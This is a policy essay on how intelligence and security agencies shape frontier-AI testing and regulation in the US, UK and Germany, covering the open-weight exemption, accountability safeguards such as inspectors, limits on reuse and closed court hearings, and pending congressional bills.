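The framework the White House finished in August also leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. The framework does not restrict open models after release. The exemption includes Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*.

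Leaving out Chinese models changes little in practice. The framework depends on companies that want the government's goodwill, and Moonshot, the Beijing developer of Kimi K3, has little reason to send the NSA an unreleased model. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at a lobbying firm, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). CAISI and UK AISI already test these models after their public release.

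The exemption matters more for American developers. Suppose a company in Texas plans to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. The framework does not cover the model, so the company cannot get a 30-day review. CAISSI could test the model if it has an agreement with the company. Otherwise, the government might first examine the model on the day of its release, when nobody can withdraw it. The framework therefore provides early tests only for models that companies can recall.

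Open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, according to tests that AISI reported in July. If the NSA decided in January that a closed model was dangerous, a criminal might be able to download a similar one by the summer.

Officials have not explained the exemption publicly. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that America loses to China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Fortune noted that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

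These reasons are economic. The NSA wants access to all models, so it might well have preferred wider coverage. Axios reported that the agency had considered warning people against using Chinese models. There is no public evidence that the NSA asked for the exemption.

Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and proposes testing every model for cyber risks, bioweapons and loss of control, possibly as a condition of selling it in the United States. Such a condition would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, but it would not stop anyone from downloading the weights abroad.

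### How loss of control reached the German debate

Germany began with cybersecurity and has since added other subjects. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's June 2026 decision seems to concern mainly the cyber risks of advanced models. The early split assigns "security" to the BSI and "safety" to BNetzA. This gives safety its own agency, but a network regulator is an unlikely body to study whether a model might deceive its users.

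Loss of control entered the German discussion through proposals from outside the government. A group of researchers suggested a broader institute in October 2025, and later proposals added loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, much as in Britain. The digital ministry has promised to widen the institute's subjects in a second phase but has not fully defined them. Loss of control is likely to be included, but the government has not yet decided.

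Industry associations want to limit this expansion. They argue that other bodies already deal competently with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. This argument is stronger in Germany than in Britain, because the EU's AI Act gives German regulators duties concerning discrimination by high-risk systems.

### Does the security label help or harm?

Supporters of the security label can point to the resources it has protected. UK AISI has £66 million a year, access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and early access to leading models. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. The label also makes alignment research easier to defend to a minister. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents misaligned AI as a risk to "our collective security", so a study of deceptive models can draw on the same political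 support as a study of hackers.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the label. The institute was a few months old in early 2024 and would have grown anyway, and companies were already giving it early access. In the United States, a focus on national security probably helped the centre survive and get models with reduced safeguards, but it did not make the centre well funded.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a focus on national security can make AI less safe. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr held that experts should measure a danger, but that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. He suggested an upper limit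 for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own, using a supposed arms race with China to justify military systems that ordinary safety engineering would reject as too unreliable. Because military standards can influence civilian ones, the lower standard might later spread to systems such as power grids. Khlaaf and Myers West think the lower standard would also weaken national security, since an unreliable model gives an enemy more to exploit.

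They are right that "how safe is safe enough?" is a political question, and the secrecy of the American threshold prevents the public from helping to answer it. But they mainly criticize companies and safety researchers, not intelligence agencies. They also regard "existential" risks as speculative, so UK AISI's work on loss of control would not reassure them much. They do not show that a security agency has lowered a limit for civilian AI. The NSA's threshold determines which models are examined more closely, and the June order sets no level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

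Their worry about military demand has better support. The June 2026 directive to give agency staff the most advanced models without delay leaves less time for testing, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a limit on autonomous weapons. In both cases officials treated caution as an obstacle, though neither case shows what happens to civilian standards.

### Did the agencies cause the change?

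Elected politicians and their appointees made all the known decisions. Kyle renamed the British institute and told Onwurah that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Lutnick changed the American centre's remit a year before the NSA got its role under the June order. German ministers chose to begin with cybersecurity. In Britain and the United States, a wish to please the AI industry and a dislike of anything resembling censorship explain why bias lost attention at least as well as pressure from intelligence services does.

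The comparison with Italy also suggests that a security agency's presence does not determine which risks a government examines. ACN has closer ties to the intelligence services than CAISSI does, but it will have to consider discrimination in recruitment software because the AI Act requires it. UK AISI, which belongs to a civilian ministry, dropped bias from its work because a minister told it to.

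The agencies could still have influenced these choices in private. They can also affect priorities without lobbying. GCHQ can tell a minister a great deal about foreign hackers, some of it secret and alarming, but it has no special knowledge of biased career advice. Someone else has to tell the minister about that, and the British institute that used to measure it has stopped.

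## Which safeguards keep the expertise and limit the harm?

Governments have tried at least six ways to use a security agency's knowledge while limiting its power over civilian companies. Most of the experience comes from fields other than AI, such as telecoms, aviation and financial sanctions. Each safeguard has gaps that an agency or a minister can exploit.

### A civilian decides and the agency advises

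One safeguard is for the agency to give written advice while a civilian regulator makes the decision and publishes its reasons, including any disagreement with the agency. Outsiders can then tell who was responsible for a mistake. The FCC's dealings with Team Telecom come close to this, although the FCC followed the team's advice in the best-known cases.

The FCC has also overruled a security department. In April 2020 it unanimously approved the satellite company Ligado's plan for a ground network on frequencies close to those used by GPS. The Defense Department had warned that the network would disrupt GPS receivers. The FCC, which has its own engineers, published an order explaining why it disagreed. Congress then sided with the Pentagon, passing several restrictions and ordering a technical review. Ligado never launched the network and filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, so the Pentagon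 got the outcome it wanted, but through a largely public process.

A regulator without its own experts can't challenge an intelligence or security agency's advice. Sweden's telecom regulator admitted as much in the Huawei case, and NIST's outside advisers reached a similar conclusion after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. If the Commerce Department took over the NSA director's decision on covered models, CAISI would need enough staff to repeat some of the NSA's tests. An agency can keep its advice off the public record by giving it over the phone or classifying all of it. A log of contacts and an unclassified summary of the advice would make both harder.

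### Separate the testers from the enforcers

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), America's aviation regulator, began asking pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Many pilots were wary because the FAA could suspend their licences. A year later the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons, and the FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

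Pralle and colleagues make a similar argument about Germany's AI institute, which is temporarily housed in two agencies with enforcement powers. A developer might share nothing with the institute for fear that BNetzA, the network regulator, would use what it learned from an unreleased model to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings about AI risks, without confidential details about particular developers.

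German industry groups also want this separation, and they would benefit from a tester that can't punish them. But the argument is sound for any institute that depends on voluntary access. It is somewhat weaker if the law makes access compulsory, although a company can comply and still be unhelpful.

Separation can be a problem when the testers find something serious. Wählisch fears that without a formal route from evaluation to action, the German institute could do impressive research that changes nothing. As a compromise similar to NASA's exceptions, a law could list the few findings that testers must pass on, such as a dangerous ability that a developer refuses to address, and protect everything else.

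In the United States, the separation between testing and enforcement is mostly formal. CAISI has no enforcement powers, but it belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau that forced Anthropic's models off the market. Even if CAISI's tests hardly affected that decision, another developer could reasonably wonder who else in the department will see its test results.

### Limit how agencies reuse information

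Australian law limits how the country's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), can reuse information. ASD also runs the national cyber centre. In 2021 its head, Rachel Noble, told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company that brought in lawyers after an attack and was slow to share information. Two weeks later ASD could still offer only generic advice, and within months hackers had attacked the company again.

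Under the "limited use" rule, which parliament passed in November 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate may share what a company voluntarily tells it about a cyber incident only for certain purposes. Regulators may not use this information to investigate or penalise the company for most breaches of civil law, and it is generally inadmissible as evidence against the company. The rule does not give the company immunity, because regulators can still demand the same facts under their own powers and the police can use the information to investigate crimes.

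Calls to ASD's cyber hotline rose by 16% to more than 42,500 in the year to June 2025. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, since calls had risen by 12% the year before and the rule was in force for only about seven months of the period.

The Australian law also does not address the danger most specific to an intelligence service, because it lets intelligence agencies use the information for their own work. It would have done little for the Danish companies that feared spies would read their traffic. Suppose the NSA tests Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, and Heron finds a flaw in hospital software. A rule copied from Australia might stop Commerce from fining Heron's developer over the results, but the NSA could still use the flaw against a foreign hospital.

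A rule for AI would have to restrict the NSA as well as the regulators. It could allow testers to use an unreleased model only for evaluation and defence, require them to report any flaws they find to the software's maker or submit them to the equities process, and require a separate contract if the NSA wanted the model for its own operations. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer can't see what the NSA does with a copy on the government's systems, and a hacker could later use techniques learned during a test. Someone outside the testing team would need access to the logs.

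### A duty to publish, with a deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has used a deadline to balance secrecy and openness. It gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details, usually whether or not a fix exists. In 2019 the team reported that makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws. The temporary secrecy protects users while engineers work on a fix, but the maker can't postpone publication indefinitely.

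A testing institute could use the same approach, but wait longer before publishing results that would help attackers. Without a legal duty to publish, publication depends on the government of the day, as the end of Britain's Huawei reports showed. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Without public results, companies can benefit selectively from the testing. Wählisch notes that they can mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

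Intelligence agencies can publish figures about very sensitive work when a law requires it. Since 2015 the Director of National Intelligence has had to release annual statistics on surveillance, so the public knows that the government had nearly 292,000 foreign targets under section 702 in 2024. Similar figures for AI could include how many models the NSA tested, how many were covered and how many developers disputed the result. Wählisch also suggests anonymised case studies and accounts of how an institute's findings changed policy.

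An agency can get around the duty to publish by classifying more or by releasing figures that reveal little. For example, the number of models covered would not show whether the tests were good. If someone outside the agency had to approve each redaction, officials would find it harder to hide mistakes by calling them secret.

### Inspectors who can read the files

New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can read the GCSB's records, open an inquiry without a minister's permission and publish an unclassified report. Parliament recommends who gets the job, and only Parliament can start the process of removing them.

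In March 2024 the Inspector-General, Brendan Horsley, revealed that the GCSB had hosted a foreign agency's signals intelligence system from 2013 to 2020. The GCSB had never told its minister about the system, and its later senior managers did not know it existed. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, but Horsley's report came about four years after the system stopped running.

That inquiry was about spying, but the Inspector-General can also review whether the GCSB acts lawfully and properly in its regulatory work. The office could have read the unpublished evidence against Spark's 5G plan. But it could only have made recommendations, and a lawful decision based on poor technical judgement might have passed its review.

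An inspector of the NSA's AI work would need people who can rerun a sample of the tests. They could check whether the threshold matches the stated risk, whether officials treated similar models alike, and whether anyone used a test copy for spying. The NSA already has an inspector general who could do some of this, but American inspectors have less protection from the president. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing several inspectors general without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

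### Courts and secret evidence

British courts can hold closed hearings, in which a judge considers secret evidence without the other side present. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence, challenges it and argues for releasing more of it. But after reading it, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the excluded party. In a case about Heron, the advocate might suspect that the NSA had tested an outdated version but be unable to ask the engineer who would know.

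Judges can reduce this problem by requiring the government to disclose the gist of its case. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that terrorism suspects under control orders must be told enough to instruct their advocates effectively, but the courts have not extended this requirement to every kind of case.

The closest commercial example is the British Treasury's October 2009 ban on dealings with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court overturned the ban in June 2013 because the Treasury had singled out the bank without good reason and had not let it respond first. The court held its first closed hearing for this case at the government's request, and several judges then said the secret evidence had made no difference. The case shows that courts can overturn a national security decision against a company, although the ruling took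 three years and eight months. It also shows that officials may insist on secrecy when they don't need it.

American courts offer companies less. In 2014 Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a naval training site, won the right to see the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence. Civil litigants have no general right to a cleared advocate, but Congress could build on the model of the surveillance court, which cleared outside lawyers have been able to advise in important cases since 2015. Judicial review would also be much more effective if officials had to rely on unclassified evidence where they could, as the FCC did against China Telecom.

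### What the think tanks propose

Liu's plan for the Federation of American Scientists would bring in outside testers and publish some of the rules. The Pentagon would choose federally funded research centres to assess the NSA's tests, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use.

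These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers, though they do depend on the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors one centre that Liu recommends, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The centre's scientists could find technical mistakes in a test, but they might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was self-serving. A civilian body would be a safer customer for the assessments.

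When officials restrict a model, the Center for American Progress wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote by Congress to override the decision, "regardless of the authority used". That breadth matters because safeguards attached only to the June order would not have covered Commerce's action against Anthropic. Commerce acted under export-control law, which is largely exempt from ordinary judicial review. The proposal does not specify who tests models or what the NSA may do with them.

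### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give the main decisions to a civilian department. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The NSA's role under the June order could continue alongside the new system unless Congress or the president ended it.

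Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of her version. The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets an under secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary make rules and gives no security agency a formal role in making them. A June draft would have had CAISI set the acceptable level of risk with help from national security agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

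The July text includes several of the six safeguards. The under secretary must consult the public on draft rules, and licensed private organisations assess the largest developers. The bill also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold developers can check for themselves, whereas the NSA's is secret. However, the amount of computing is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the GAO, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry.

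The bill has weaker safeguards against secrecy. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a provision that would let developers redact their published reports for reasons that include national security. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the assessments sent to the under secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an assessor would have no duty to consider the harm that the NSA could lawfully do with a model.

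Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would have independent organisations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. However, a developer could challenge the refusal of a formal licence in court more easily than it could challenge the NSA's label, because a refusal would normally be a final decision with legal consequences.

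The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills, but it does the least to separate testers from enforcers, because the same department would both test models and block them.

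Hashim and colleagues describe no role for security agencies in either MONITOR or SAFE, but an agency could still gain one through Commerce's choice of advisers and testers. CAISI's agreements already let evaluators from across government take part, so an evaluator inside a company under SAFE might be on loan from the NSA. A limit on reuse would be especially important then, because that person could see far more of the company's work than a tester with access to one model.

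### Can safeguards keep up with new models?

Developers now release new models every few weeks, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. Safeguards that delay every release would be expensive and could hold back models that help people defend their networks. Liu concedes that outside assessors would take extra time, but considers this manageable because the research centres are already equipped for the work.

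Most of the six safeguards need not delay a release. A limit on reuse applies from the first day of testing, and separating testers from enforcers only requires organising staff differently. Inspectors and courts can examine a decision months later. Only a civilian decision and a chance for the developer to reply have to come before release, and both could fit into the June order's 30 days. If the NSA finished testing Heron on day 18, the developer could get an unclassified summary on day 20 and reply by day 24, and a Commerce official could decide by day 28.

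An emergency may leave no time even for that. In such cases, American judges can already issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. If the same limit had applied to the export-control order of 12 June, Commerce would have had to justify an extension by 26 June, five days before Anthropic's models returned.

Lawmakers must also decide what happens if the testers miss a deadline. When Team Telecom was slow, applicants had to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would do the opposite and let a developer release its model if CAISI had not finished testing in time. This gives officials a reason to hurry, but the institute warns that the check is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. It also suggests that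 government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

Officials don't need to repeat every test after a small update. The July version of FRONTIER would require Commerce to define which changes are substantial enough to need a new assessment, a question the June order leaves open. Courts will remain too slow to help with many models, but a ruling requiring the government to give reasons or disclose a summary of its evidence would still protect later developers.
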